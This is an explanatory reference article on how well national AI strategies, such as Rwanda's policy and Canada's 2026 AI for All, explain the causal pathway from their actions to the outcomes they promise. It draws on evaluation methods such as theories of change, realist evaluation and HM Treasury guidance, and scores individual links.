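# Do national AI strategies say how deployment will produce the outcomes they promise?

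## National AI strategies and the idea of a causal pathway

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims and actions for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI) across a country. Rwanda has had one, the National AI Policy, since 2023. In its first priority area, the government promised "a highly skilled workforce" with AI literacy. A summary of the implementation plan lists six activities for achieving this: a skills gap assessment, a professional training programme, a study of tax incentives, tax relief and grants for employers who retrain their staff, a yearly calendar of AI meet-ups, and an apprenticeship scheme. Each activity has a lead institution and a timeline. The main measure of success is the number of professionals trained in data and AI-related skills. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya,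 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials who write such strategies, reproduces the summary as an example of a simple and clear plan.

The number of people trained goes up whenever someone finishes a course. The workforce becomes more skilled only if the course taught something usable, and the economy gains only if the graduate then finds an employer who can use those skills and stays in the country. To understand how training will produce the result the government wants, evaluators, who study whether public programmes work, look for a causal pathway, the ordered steps by which an action leads to an outcome.

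### What governments put in an AI strategy

Canada published the first national AI strategy, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries for documents that deal strictly with AI and cover the whole country, whether titled "strategy", "action plan" or "policy framework". They found that 49 countries had published one by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. Emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

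Any such count depends on what qualifies as a national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin left out general digital strategies with a chapter on AI, which are all that some governments have. The State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), for which twelve national audit offices shared information, found government-approved AI strategies in some countries and, in others, broader digital strategies, standalone initiatives or drafts that governments had not formally adopted.

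The ministry for digital affairs or communications often leads the drafting through a task force, but governments differ in whom they involve. Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence with members from across government and independent experts. Nigeria held a four-day workshop where more than 120 researchers, companies and civil society groups produced a draft. Many low- and middle-income countries also get technical help from the World Bank, UNESCO or the United Nations Development Programme, which may be one reason the strategies resemble each other.

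National AI strategies resemble each other. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure: a diagnosis of the country's position in AI, followed by actions on research, education and workforce, digital infrastructure, ethics and regulation, and the use of AI in particular sectors. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded in detail, 71 include support for national AI research, 68 include ethical use of AI, 61 include building national capacity and 59 include the ambition to become an AI leader. Human rights are a goal in 23, and fewer than 30 emphasize legislation and regulation. Newer strategies give more space to computing power, data under national control and safety. They also promise the public more. Canada's strategy of June 2026, for example, commits the government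 to free AI training for everyone in the country and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031 (*Conditional Endorsement*, 2026).

Few of these strategies can deliver their outcomes alone. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a strategy can supply resources without giving anyone an enforceable right to a result. The government pays for computing centres and courses, but firms decide whether to adopt AI, universities decide whom to teach, and hospitals decide what to buy. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says the benefits of AI "are not automatic" and lists gaps in infrastructure, data, skills and institutions that could hinder them. The more a pathway depends on other people's decisions, the more a government has to explain why those people will act as it hopes.

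### A pathway in one hospital programme

Suppose a health ministry, acting on its AI strategy, buys software that checks each brain scan as it leaves the scanner and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. The ministry hopes that fewer patients will die or end up disabled.

The *inputs* are what the ministry puts in: money, licences, technicians' time. An *output* is something that the programme directly delivers, here working software in forty hospitals. An *outcome* is a change in the world that the outputs should bring about, such as earlier treatment and, later, fewer deaths. (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya keep a separate word, "impacts", for the broad and long-term changes. Here "outcome" covers both.)

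Between the output and the last outcome lie several *links*, each a step from one state of affairs to the next:

1. The software flags the scans that really show a bleed.
2. The radiologist opens those scans sooner.
3. The surgical team hears of the bleed sooner and operates sooner.
4. Patients who have their operation sooner recover better.

Each link needs a *mechanism*, which explains why the link should hold by stating what people, firms or systems will do differently and why. Radiologists will open the flagged scans sooner because they work down the list from the top and urgent scans used to wait behind routine ones. Writing the mechanism down also shows its limits. In a small hospital where two scans are waiting at any time, reordering the list saves almost no time.

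An *assumption* is a condition outside the programme's control that must hold for a link to work. Earlier reports lead to earlier operations only if a surgeon and an operating theatre are free at three in the morning, which the software cannot influence. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes assumptions as "untested" conditions necessary for activities to lead to outputs, outputs to outcomes and outcomes to impacts.

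An *indicator* is a measure that tracks an output or an outcome, ideally with a baseline and a target. The ministry might choose the median time from scan to report, with a baseline of 60 minutes and a target of 30. Say that after a year the median in the forty hospitals has fallen to 40 minutes. How much of the improvement is due to the software? That depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, but similar hospitals without the software can stand in for it. If their median fell from 60 minutes to 50 over the same year, perhaps because the health service hired more radiologists, then the sum is simple:

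(60 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 10 minutes.

The software accounts for about half of the gain, provided that both groups of hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Working out that share is called *attribution*. Under the OECD's definition, the policy explicitly does not have to be the only cause of a change. The ten minutes concern an early part of the pathway, and finding out whether fewer patients died requires a separate indicator.

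### Logic models and theories of change

Most governments that plan a programme in this way start with a logic model, which is a table or diagram of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. The logic model for the scan software could be a single row.

| Inputs | Activities | Outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase budget, licences, technicians | Install the software, train radiology staff | Working software in 40 hospitals | Faster reports, earlier operations, fewer deaths |

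Everything in the row may be true and the programme may still fail, because the row gives no reason why one column should lead to the next. A theory of change gives those reasons in a written account of the pathway, with its mechanisms, its assumptions and the evidence behind them. An entry for the radiologist's link might read: "Staff will report urgent scans sooner because they read from the top of the list and these hospitals have long queues. This assumes that false alarms stay rare enough for staff to keep trusting the flags. A trial in comparable hospitals found shorter reporting times." A radiologist could dispute each of those sentences but would find very little to dispute in the table. In practice, the labels "logic model" and "theory of change" overlap. Some logic models have a column for assumptions, and many diagrams titled "theory of change" are only boxes and arrows, so a document's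 contents are a better guide than its title to whether it gives reasons.

The World Bank handbook contains a results chain for an imaginary AI strategy that works as a logic model in this sense. Arrows lead from actions, such as national retraining programmes and a shared computing platform, to goals such as an "AI-ready" workforce, and from those goals to a mission of economic growth and a better quality of life. The diagram gives no mechanism for any of the arrows. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya offer the chain as a simplified illustration, and they ask for clear links between cause and effect in the surrounding text. But an official who copied the diagram would connect actions to outcomes without explaining how one produces the other.

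Their sample indicators have a related weakness. For a scheme of grants, loans and tax breaks that helps small firms adopt AI, they propose tracking employee growth at firms that use AI as one sign of how AI might be affecting jobs. But the firms that can spend money on AI may well be those that are already growing. The indicator would then rise even if neither the scheme nor AI had created any jobs, and evaluators could detect the mistake only by using a counterfactual.

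The word "mechanism" causes some confusion. Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of strategies into goals, approaches and principles, and define approaches as the mechanisms for pursuing the goals. The most common approach they find is support for national AI research. An evaluator would call that an activity, and would use "mechanism" to mean whatever leads a domestic firm to take up the research and use it.

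### Where the idea came from

Studies of these chains usually start with a case in Oakland, California, although *Theoretical foundations and design principles* (2020) traces relevant scholarship to years before it. In the late 1960s a federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, set out to create permanent jobs there for people from minority groups. It would pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later reassessment, describes promising conditions in which money was available, local leaders seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict. After several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", namely the need to reach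 agreements and then keep them.

If a pathway has *n* links, and each holds with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole pathway holds with probability *pⁿ*. Ten links at 90% each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. Alexander (2008), in *Improbable Implementation*, calls this a paradox because many federal programmes do succeed, although the model makes it hard to see how any could.

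The formula's weak point is its assumption that the links are independent. Alexander recounts that another scholar, Bowen, relaxed this assumption and the chances of success improved. Officials who fail at a step can try again. If each of the ten links allows a second attempt with the same 90% chance, the probability of success rises to 99% per link and to about 90% for the whole pathway. Early success can also win over people who were undecided, which makes later steps easier. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for a real programme, but it is still a good reason to list and count the links and to ask which ones allow a second attempt.

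The Oakland case was a failure to carry out a plan. Around 1980 the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian pointed out that officials may also carry out a plan faithfully and achieve nothing because it rests on a mistake about the world. One of their conditions for effective implementation was an adequate causal theory, which has two parts. Policymakers must understand the main links between what the government does and what it wants to achieve, and the officials in charge must have authority over enough of those links to reach the goal. The second part is a problem for AI strategies, because a digital ministry may understand well how AI could raise productivity in small firms but control only the grant it gives them.

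The American sociologist Carol Weiss turned the same idea into a way of evaluating programmes, called theory-based evaluation, which she developed from the 1970s to the 1990s. The evaluator sets out each step by which a programme is meant to produce its outcome, then collects evidence on every step instead of measuring only the final outcome. If the outcome doesn't appear, the evaluator can see which step failed. Weiss strictly distinguished a programme's activities from the mechanisms that produce its outcomes. When a counselling programme on contraception leads to fewer pregnancies, the counselling is the activity. The mechanism may be knowledge that the women gained, confidence in dealing with their partners, or a weaker taboo in the community, and each of these would call for a different programme next time. Governments have since included the approach in their guidance, such as the UK's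 Magenta Book.

### Stated, plausible, or shown to work

Debate about AI strategies often runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A careful reader can tell from government documents whether a government has stated a causal pathway, without judging whether the policy is any good. But the pathway may not be in the strategy itself. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* compares eight jurisdictions and concludes that the proper unit of analysis is a country's whole portfolio of laws, guidance and programmes. Likewise, the reasoning behind a training scheme may be in a budget paper or a business case. If a strategy leaves out the mechanisms, that doesn't prove that nobody in the ministry had thought of them.

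Judging whether a pathway is plausible requires evidence from outside the document, such as trials of similar software, the record of earlier training schemes, and facts about local queues or employers. A government can state every link in full and still be wrong about most of them. Someone can and should assess plausibility before the money is spent, though at that stage they can only judge how likely the pathway is to work.

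Finding out whether a strategy worked requires measuring outcomes afterwards and comparing them with an estimate of what would have happened without it. A plausible plan can fail, as in Oakland, where each step looked reasonable but the project stalled. A promised outcome can also have another cause. Reporting times in the forty hospitals could halve because of new staff while the software went unused, and a minister could still present the figures as a success for AI.

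Much of the published information on AI strategies covers only what governments have said. Stanford HAI warns that its map of national strategies records policy intent, not progress. In *Who Can Change Course*, a review of national control over AI, Tran (2026) similarly distinguishes formal arrangements from documented operation. An official announcement can establish that a body has a mandate, but evidence that it does its job has to come from an evaluation. Such evaluations are scarce. Almost every OECD country uses AI somewhere in government, but only 28% systematically assess its financial and other impacts, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*.

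## Setting the standard a pathway must meet

Checking whether a government has stated a causal pathway requires a standard. The UK government has published a detailed one for its own officials in HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance on evaluating policies, programmes and projects. The Treasury revised it in May 2026 for the first time in six years. Whether or not departments have to follow it, the guidance is useful here because it describes what a government should be able to write down before it acts.

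### What a theory of change should contain

HM Treasury treats the theory of change as part of the first step in any evaluation. Officials should set out the problem, the change they want, the chain of events that should bring it about, the main actors, the groups affected and the conditions the programme needs. They should also list their assumptions and the strength of the evidence for each, and describe the wider context, such as other policies that might push in the same direction. They do this by collecting existing evidence and working through the plan with the people who will deliver and use the programme, who may have different ideas of how it works.

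In a more rigorous version, officials name the precise mechanism behind each step and any others that could produce the same outcome. They can also write a "negative programme theory", which lists all the reasons the steps might not happen. For the scan software described earlier, the list might say that radiologists could stop trusting the flags after a week of false alarms, or that surgeons could hear about a bleed sooner but have no free operating theatre.

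Logic models and diagrams only represent a theory of change, according to a footnote. By that standard, the results chain in the World Bank's handbook is only a representation. Its arrows are unexplained, so someone still has to write the theory itself.

HM Treasury also distinguishes evaluation from benefits management. Benefits managers define the improvements a project should bring and track whether they happen, without asking why. Rwanda's count of trained professionals is a tool for this kind of tracking. Evaluators ask how the change came about and whether it would have happened anyway.

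Before crediting a programme with a change, evaluators have to address rival explanations. HM Treasury lists broader trends, coincidence, other policies and selection bias, which arises when the people or places that take part differ from the rest at the outset. Occasionally evaluators don't need a comparison group because there is no serious rival explanation, as when a project brings a water supply to a village and households then spend less time collecting water. Few promises in an AI strategy are that simple, because productivity and employment change for many reasons unrelated to AI.

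The *Magenta Book* sets no minimum standard for a theory of change. HM Treasury accepts anything from a simple description to a complex analysis, and it leaves officials to judge how much analysis each programme needs.

### What is particular to AI

A separate annex, HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, is for officials who evaluate AI systems in central government and public services, such as a chatbot on a government website. Applying it to a whole national strategy therefore goes beyond its intended purpose. The current version dates from July 2025, and the 2026 revision of the Magenta Book did not replace it. According to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the new material on AI concerns evaluators' own use of AI tools.

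In the annex, HM Treasury asks for a "fully specified and comprehensive" theory of change. It warns that a simplified version, covering only the results officials want, will probably miss unintended effects and overlook the evidence for key assumptions. AI makes both problems worse. Even specialists often struggle to explain why a system makes a particular decision, people's reactions to the system are hard to predict, and there have been few impact evaluations. HM Treasury therefore suggests a "pre-mortem", a session in which participants imagine the programme has failed and propose plausible reasons. It also recommends using the results of red teaming, in which expert users try to expose a system's weaknesses before its release.

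AI systems may also change during a trial, and an ordinary trial works best if the programme stays the same throughout. A team may revise an AI tool every few weeks, the tool may learn from new data, and better technology may replace it. The version that produced the long-term outcomes may be gone by the time they appear. HM Treasury's answer is to evaluate in rounds, from small tests to a pilot to the full roll-out, and to record which model was in use. Evidence for a link in an AI pathway is therefore tied to the versions tested at the time, and a five-year strategy may outlast the models behind its early evidence.

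Baselines are harder to establish too. Hospitals can look up how long scans went unread before the software was introduced. But if an AI system lets an office do something it has never done, there may be no earlier figure to compare with. If the system supports a task that depends on judgement, such as briefing a minister, probably nobody measured the quality of the work before. HM Treasury advises evaluators to choose the most important measures early, collect them before the roll-out, and record exactly what "business as usual" was.

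An AI system may help some groups and harm others. Its training data may represent some people poorly, it may pursue its objective in a way nobody intended, or people with certain disabilities may find it difficult to use. It can also narrow gaps between groups, because a well-trained system may be less biased than the person who did the job before. To detect these differences, a trial needs enough participants from each group that matters, which may mean recruiting extra people from small groups and correcting for this in the overall result. If a theory of change promises "better services" without saying for whom, evaluators won't know from it which groups to recruit.

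HM Treasury illustrates several of these points with an invented grant scheme for people who cut their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI system flags applications that may be fraudulent, for example because two contain photographs of the same evidence, and a grant officer makes the decision. The theory of change also includes an unwanted pathway, in which officers rely too heavily on the flags and reject honest applicants. In the imagined trial, two groups of officers, one with the system and one without, each assess about 20,000 applications. The group with the system rejects 10% and the other 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications. Nobody can observe directly whether a rejection was correct, so the evaluators look at appeals and find that the same share of rejections is overturned in both groups. HM Treasury takes this to suggest that the extra rejections did not disadvantage legitimate applicants.

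The figures don't support that conclusion unless no appeal succeeded. Suppose appeals overturn 2% of rejections in both groups. Officers without the system rejected 1,000 applications and those with it rejected 2,000, so appeals would have exposed 20 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. Twice as many honest applicants would have been turned away at first, even though the share of rejections overturned was the same. Counting successful appeals per application instead of per rejection would have revealed the problem. Even a good theory of change that names the right risk can fail if its indicator is poorly chosen.

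### Context, mechanism and outcome

In the grant scheme, the result depends on how officers respond to the flags. Realist evaluation, an approach that the British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in 1997, focuses on such responses. *Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004) argues that a programme offers resources, and that its success depends on how people interpret and use them. For example, a campaign for brushing twice a day protects the teeth only of people who notice the message, accept it and act on it, whereas fluoride in the water supply protects anyone who drinks it. Most measures in a national AI strategy resemble the brushing campaign, since a firm has to apply for the grant, buy the software and then change how its staff work.

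Pawson and Tilley call this process of interpreting and acting on what a programme offers a "mechanism". They warn that neither a long sequence of steps nor a component of the programme is a mechanism. Their main example is a primary school breakfast club, which might improve attention in class because the children have eaten, because it gathers them in one place before they can get into trouble, or because they use up their gossip and high spirits before lessons begin. It might also make things worse if nobody with authority is in charge and the children spend the time messing about.

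A logic model would show all of these the same way, with breakfasts as the output and better attention as the outcome. But they call for different decisions. The school could save money by handing out food in the classroom, which would work if the food matters but would lose the benefit if the supervised time matters.

The second term in Pawson and Tilley's framework is *context*, the conditions that determine whether a mechanism operates. A prison course may give inmates skills and qualifications, but these lead to a settled life only if they have a stable home to return to and an employer willing to hire a former prisoner. Context therefore includes much more than geography, and for an AI training scheme it might include the age of a firm's computers or whether managers allow junior staff to change a procedure.

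The third term, *outcomes*, refers to a pattern of results. Pawson and Tilley expect any national programme to have winners and losers, so they want several measures for different groups instead of a single verdict. For a programme that hands out free smoke alarms, counting the alarms that people have installed properly and still maintain years later may show how it works, and for whom, better than long-term figures for deaths by fire.

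HM Treasury's *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation condenses the scheme into a formula:

context + mechanism = outcome.

The plus sign is loose shorthand. The formula is a reminder to state all three together, as a hypothesis that evidence could contradict. One of the guide's examples is a scheme in which residents mark their belongings to prevent burglary. Evaluators identified four possible mechanisms. Marking might make goods harder to sell, make thieves easier to convict, help the police return goods to their owners more often, or keep burglars away because they expected trouble. A researcher then tested the scheme in three fairly isolated villages, with heavy publicity and a police officer inviting every household to take part. Burglaries fell significantly, and the evidence pointed towards deterrence. The researcher suggested that the stickers in participants' windows, rather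 than the marks, might have deterred burglars. A town that copied the marking without the stickers and publicity might therefore have seen no fall in burglaries.

Even official guidance can blur the distinction. HM Treasury defines a mechanism as the combination of a programme's resources and a person's response to them. It then compares a programme to gunpowder and calls the spark the mechanism, but by its own definition the spark is only the resource and the powder's reaction is the response.

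When a strategy takes a training scheme from another country or expands a pilot from one city to all of them, the conditions will differ, and officials need some idea of what made the scheme work to judge whether it will work again. Knowing the mechanism matters less for a treatment that stays the same and goes to similar patients. This is the case with psychiatric drugs, which HM Treasury gives as an example. Doctors prescribe many of them because they know how outcomes vary with the dose, although they understand little of the causal pathway.

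### A scoring sheet for links

The scoring sheet below is original to this reference, and no government or evaluation body has adopted it. The requirement for assumptions, evidence and rival explanations comes from HM Treasury's guidance, and the distinction between a step and a mechanism comes from Pawson and Tilley. The sheet scores one link at a time, in this example the radiologist's link from the hospital programme, where flagged scans should lead to faster reports.

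| Score | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, absent | Nothing that connects the two states of affairs | The plan mentions the software and a target for fewer deaths, but never reporting times |
| 1, asserted | A statement that one leads to the other | "The software will speed up reporting." |
| 2, mechanism named | What people, firms or systems will do differently, and why | "Radiologists read from the top of the list, so urgent scans will no longer wait behind routine ones." |
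| 3, mechanism with assumptions and evidence | The mechanism, the conditions it needs, and evidence that bears on this link | The same, plus "This assumes that false alarms stay rare. A trial in comparable hospitals found shorter reporting times." |

A document that gives a mechanism and an assumption but no evidence scores 2. One that cites a trial but gives no mechanism scores 1, with a note about the trial. This is harsh on anything that resembles the psychiatric drugs, but without a mechanism a reader can't tell whether the result would carry over to new conditions. To count towards a 3, the evidence must concern the link in question and be available to the reader. A study showing that software detects bleeds accurately is evidence for the first link in the hospital pathway, but not much evidence of how quickly radiologists open the scans.

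Alongside the score, the sheet has three yes-or-no entries:

- Is there an indicator for the link, with a baseline?
- Does the document name a body responsible for the link?
- Does it consider a rival explanation for the change it hopes to see?

These entries don't count toward the score because they don't show how a plan's activities will produce its promised outcomes. Rwanda's plan names a lead institution and a timeline for every activity, which is good administration but doesn't explain why trained people will find work that uses their skills. If these entries earned points, a plan could make up for missing explanations with administrative detail.

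The scores are ranks, and the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 2 to 3. It is therefore better to report how many links received each score than to report an average, which would mean very little. A score also does not measure whether a link is true, since a bare assertion may turn out to be correct. Coders may disagree on borderline cases, so any count across many strategies has to report how often they agreed.

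### Why links and not whole documents

Scoring each claim in a strategy, such as "AI will raise productivity in small firms", is slower than giving the whole strategy a single grade, but more informative. A government may explain its training programme well and its computing programme not at all, and a single grade would hide that difference. However, a claim usually depends on several causal links, and it can fail at any of them.

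The formula from the Oakland debate, *pⁿ*, shows how much a single link can matter. If a pathway has five independent links, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If four links stay at 80% and one drops to 20%, the average falls only from 80% to 68%, but the chance that the whole pathway holds falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%, a quarter of what it was. A reader who looks only at a plan's general quality could easily miss the weak link.

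The independence assumption ignores that links often succeed or fail for a shared reason. Suppose half of the hospitals in a programme are well run and each link has a 95% chance of holding there, while the other half are badly run and each link has a 65% chance. The average for each link is still 80%, but all five links hold in about 77% of the well-run hospitals and 12% of the others, or 44% overall instead of 33%. Using the averages understates the programme's chances and does not show where it will work, which is what Pawson and Tilley mean by context.

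If all anyone knows is that each of the five links is 80% likely to hold, the chance that the whole pathway holds could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the links always hold or fail together, and 0 if exactly one link fails every time, with each link failing equally often. Only the upper limit is firm, because a pathway can never be more likely to hold than its weakest link.

An assessor can avoid assuming that the links are independent by estimating, in order, how likely each link is to hold if all the earlier ones have. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact chance that the whole pathway holds. The outcome may still arrive by another pathway, so its overall chance can be higher. For example, two independent pathways with a 33% chance each give the outcome a 55% chance. Links can also hold in part, as when a course improves people's skills a little, and a yes-or-no judgement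 can't capture that.

Scoring each link can penalize strategies for giving more detail. A ministry that spells out ten steps can be criticized on all ten, while one that goes straight from "computing capacity" to "economic growth" can be criticized on only one. The assessor therefore has to list the links, based on what would need to happen to produce the outcome, before looking for them in the document. Skipped steps then score zero. The lowest score on each claim's pathway shows where the government's explanation is weakest.

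### How much to expect of a strategy

A strategy may score low only because its explanation is in another document. Under HM Treasury's rules, officials first assess a programme's evaluation needs in its strategic business case, and they should have decided who will collect the data by the full business case. An official who followed these rules would put most of the reasoning in business cases, which readers of a national strategy are unlikely to read.

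The fairest solution is to give two scores, one for the strategy alone and one that includes companion documents. The first shows what an ordinary reader learns from the strategy, and the second shows what the government has explained anywhere in public. A companion document should count if it covers the same action and the government published it before the results came in, because officials who know the results can adjust the explanation to fit them. Unpublished papers can't count because nobody outside the government can check them.

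A strategy also can't explain everything at full length. Fifty actions with four links each would fill a hundred pages at half a page per link. HM Treasury asks for proportionate effort, with a light touch for low-risk programmes that rest on good evidence and much more for those that are costly, prominent, uncertain or likely to produce new knowledge. In the annex it adds that many AI programmes meet the criteria for more effort and need more evaluation than an ordinary programme of similar size. The novelty of AI is therefore a reason for a strategy to explain more.

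It is reasonable to expect a strategy to name the mechanism, a score of 2, for every link behind its headline promises, and to reach 3 where a link is expensive and evidence exists. If nobody has tested an expensive link, the score stays at 2, and the government should say so and explain how it plans to test the link. Programme documents can supply the rest. For large programmes with many elements, HM Treasury suggests a series of models, each covering a different aspect. For projects that share a location, it recommends an overall theory of change describing how they should interact. A national strategy could do the same and explain, for instance, why a new computing centre will stand idle unless the new university courses produce people who can use it.

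### One link from a Canadian department

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) covers a single federal department, which manages fisheries, protects aquatic ecosystems and operates the country's civilian fleet. It is a convenient test, though not a national AI strategy, because the department sets out its reasoning in a one-page logic model in an annex. The model leads from thirteen actions to immediate outcomes, which the department expects in the first year, then to intermediate outcomes over a three-year roadmap, and finally to a single ultimate outcome that includes more resilient marine ecosystems, safer navigation and effective search and rescue.

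One of the actions is to strengthen employees' AI skills through courses, workshops and leadership training. The matching intermediate outcome is "Employees' AI competencies enhance performance." In the notes to the model, the department explains that targeted training will make employees better able to use AI in decision-making, which will lead to "more informed decisions". The link to score is between employees being able to use AI and employees making better-informed decisions.

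| Entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1, asserted | The department states that skills lead to better decisions, but not why employees would use them |
| Indicator with baseline | No | It will track attendance, course completion and the use of AI skills at work, but prints no baseline |
| Responsible body | No | It leaves the division of responsibilities to annual implementation plans |
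| Rival explanation | No | It mentions none for this link |

There is a case for a 2, because the department writes elsewhere in the strategy that AI improves decision-making through "rapid, accurate data analysis", and a generous reader could combine the two passages into a mechanism. But the analysis is only what Pawson and Tilley call the resource, and neither passage describes how employees would respond to it. An employee who has finished the course may still have no time to consult a model, may distrust its output, or may have a manager who prefers the old method.

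To reach a 3, the department would have to be more specific about one kind of decision. This invented entry is specific enough for fisheries scientists to dispute every part of it: "Staff who advise on fishing quotas will use the AI forecast because it will be ready before the quota meeting, and the course will have taught them when to doubt it. This assumes recent survey data are available for each stock. In a pilot, advisers who had the forecast predicted the next survey's results more accurately than those who did not."

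According to the strategy, the department is carrying out a separate Data Strategy to make its data easier to find, share and use. Decisions might therefore improve because employees have better data, even if they never open an AI tool. If the department chose at random which teams took the course first, it could compare them with the teams still waiting, who would have the same improved data. HM Treasury's annex includes this kind of staggered start among its options for AI trials.

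Some of the department's best reasoning is outside the logic model. In the opening pages, it describes how computer vision could automatically identify the species and size of fish in electronic monitoring on vessels, and how better monitoring could reduce bycatch, the unintended catch of other species. This readily suggests a testable mechanism, that crews could fish more selectively when they know the system will identify everything they bring aboard. In the logic model, the department reduces this to the phrase "Scalable AI solutions", next to a box where it promises better fisheries management.

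## Reconstructing the pathway in one strategy, Canada's AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's new national AI strategy, AI for All, at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026. The 50-page document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), suits a full reconstruction because the government sets out its reasoning in a few sentences near the front and gives figures for its main promises. KPMG (2026) puts the total commitment at more than $2.3 billion. All amounts here are in Canadian dollars.

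### What the government promises

The government lists eleven outcomes, but several are outputs, such as free AI training, AI agents for every post-secondary student and a public supercomputer. Three are changes in the economy that depend mostly on what firms decide.

| Promise | Starting point in the list | Date in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Business adoption of AI rises to 60% | 12% | 2034 |
| GDP rises by 3%, "representing nearly $200 billion" | None | None |
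| Adoption helps create up to 250,000 jobs | None | 2031 |

The promise of up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people is closer to an output than an outcome, and it is the most precisely specified of all the promises. Two federal student job programmes will provide 45,000 places, other initiatives 35,000, and Mitacs, which arranges research internships, 10,000. It is unclear whether these places count towards the 250,000.

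In Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau called the lack of clear timelines one of the strategy's biggest blind spots and asked who in government would answer for the results. His criticism of the timelines is partly unfair, since the adoption target has a baseline and a date, and the jobs, placements and supercomputer all have a 2031 deadline. But he is right to ask who is accountable. Individual programmes have owners, such as the Business Development Bank of Canada for one set of loans, but the government names nobody responsible for reaching 60% or 3%.

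### The stated chain

The government "asserts that adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians." To benefit from AI, people must learn to use it, and to use it they must trust it. Opportunity and national control over the technology then ensure that adoption produces benefits. The next day's news release, the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), repeats the chain almost word for word. Put in order, it runs:

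safeguards and training → trust → adoption → productivity, growth and jobs.

The table divides the pathway into smaller links and lists the main actions for each. It also gives the score for each link's explanation on the scoring sheet, from 0 (absent) to 3 (a mechanism with assumptions and evidence).

| Link | Main actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lead people to trust AI | Privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification label | 1 |
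| Training leads people to use AI | National AI Literacy Initiative, $30 million for digital skills training in schools | 2 |
| Trust leads people and firms to adopt AI | None of its own | 2 |
| Finance and advice lead firms to adopt AI | $500 million in bank financing, $500 million through regional agencies, tax relief, an online self-assessment tool | 2 |
| Adoption raises productivity and GDP | $200 million health mission, faster adoption in government services | 2 |
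| Adoption creates jobs | Work placements, a review of mid-career training | 1, or 2 with a companion document |
| Public money and purchasing help Canadian AI firms grow at home | $500 million growth fund, $700 million for computing power, federal contracts | 2 |
| Higher productivity raises pay | None | 0 |

### Trust and training

The government says that its "rules and safeguards" will "build and maintain trust", but it doesn't explain why a person who distrusts AI would feel differently after a privacy law passes. It comes closest to an explanation when it writes that "clear signals of safety and accountability" help people and businesses make informed choices, but some may make an informed choice not to use AI.

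The strategy leaves out the step in which a label lets a wary shop owner tell a sound product from a bad one and so stop avoiding them all. This mechanism is plausible, and officials may well have had it in mind, but an assessor who added it would raise the score from 1 to 2 for the assessor's own work. It is better to score what the government published and write down the missing sentence as a suggestion.

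Later events don't change this score either. *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (Balu, 2026) noted at the launch that the government had given no timeline for its new rules. By July the government had tabled legislation on privacy, deepfakes and social media, according to *Q&A* (Soltys, 2026). Tabling legislation is progress on an activity, but it doesn't explain why that activity should produce trust.

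The strategy explains training better. It says courses will teach people to judge what AI produces and to spot bias, misinformation and privacy risks, which will give them the confidence to use it. This explanation includes both a response and a reason, so it scores 2. The supporting evidence covers only outputs, such as the 125,000 students the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute trains each year. The government does not report whether any of them went on to use AI more.

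People may not need training to start using AI, although the chain makes it a precondition. The government reports that 37% of individuals in Canada use AI and that 24% have had any AI training. The two figures may come from different surveys, but they suggest that many people start using AI without a course. *Conditional Endorsement* cites a similar finding, that almost half of workers who used AI tools at work had no formal training. Courses could still help people use AI well, but that benefit might not show up in the adoption rate. Courses could even lower the rate, because people who learn to spot errors may decide to use AI less. The government says it wants people to decide for themselves where AI belongs in their lives.

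*Conditional Endorsement* also suggests some ways the training could fail. The researchers built 3,200 AI agents from the profiles of Canadians who had taken part in an international survey of adult skills, and had them rate 20 policies from the strategy. Of the ratings for support, 99.5% fell in the upper half of the scale, but only 35.9% of the ratings for improving adults' AI literacy did. Agents modelled on people who had never used a digital device expected to benefit in 12.3% of their ratings, compared with 63.4% for those modelled on frequent users. Simulated answers are not evidence of what Canadians think, and the agents rated every policy on literacy, whatever its main purpose. Still, officials could check the agents' objections, such as the cost of taking part, with real people.

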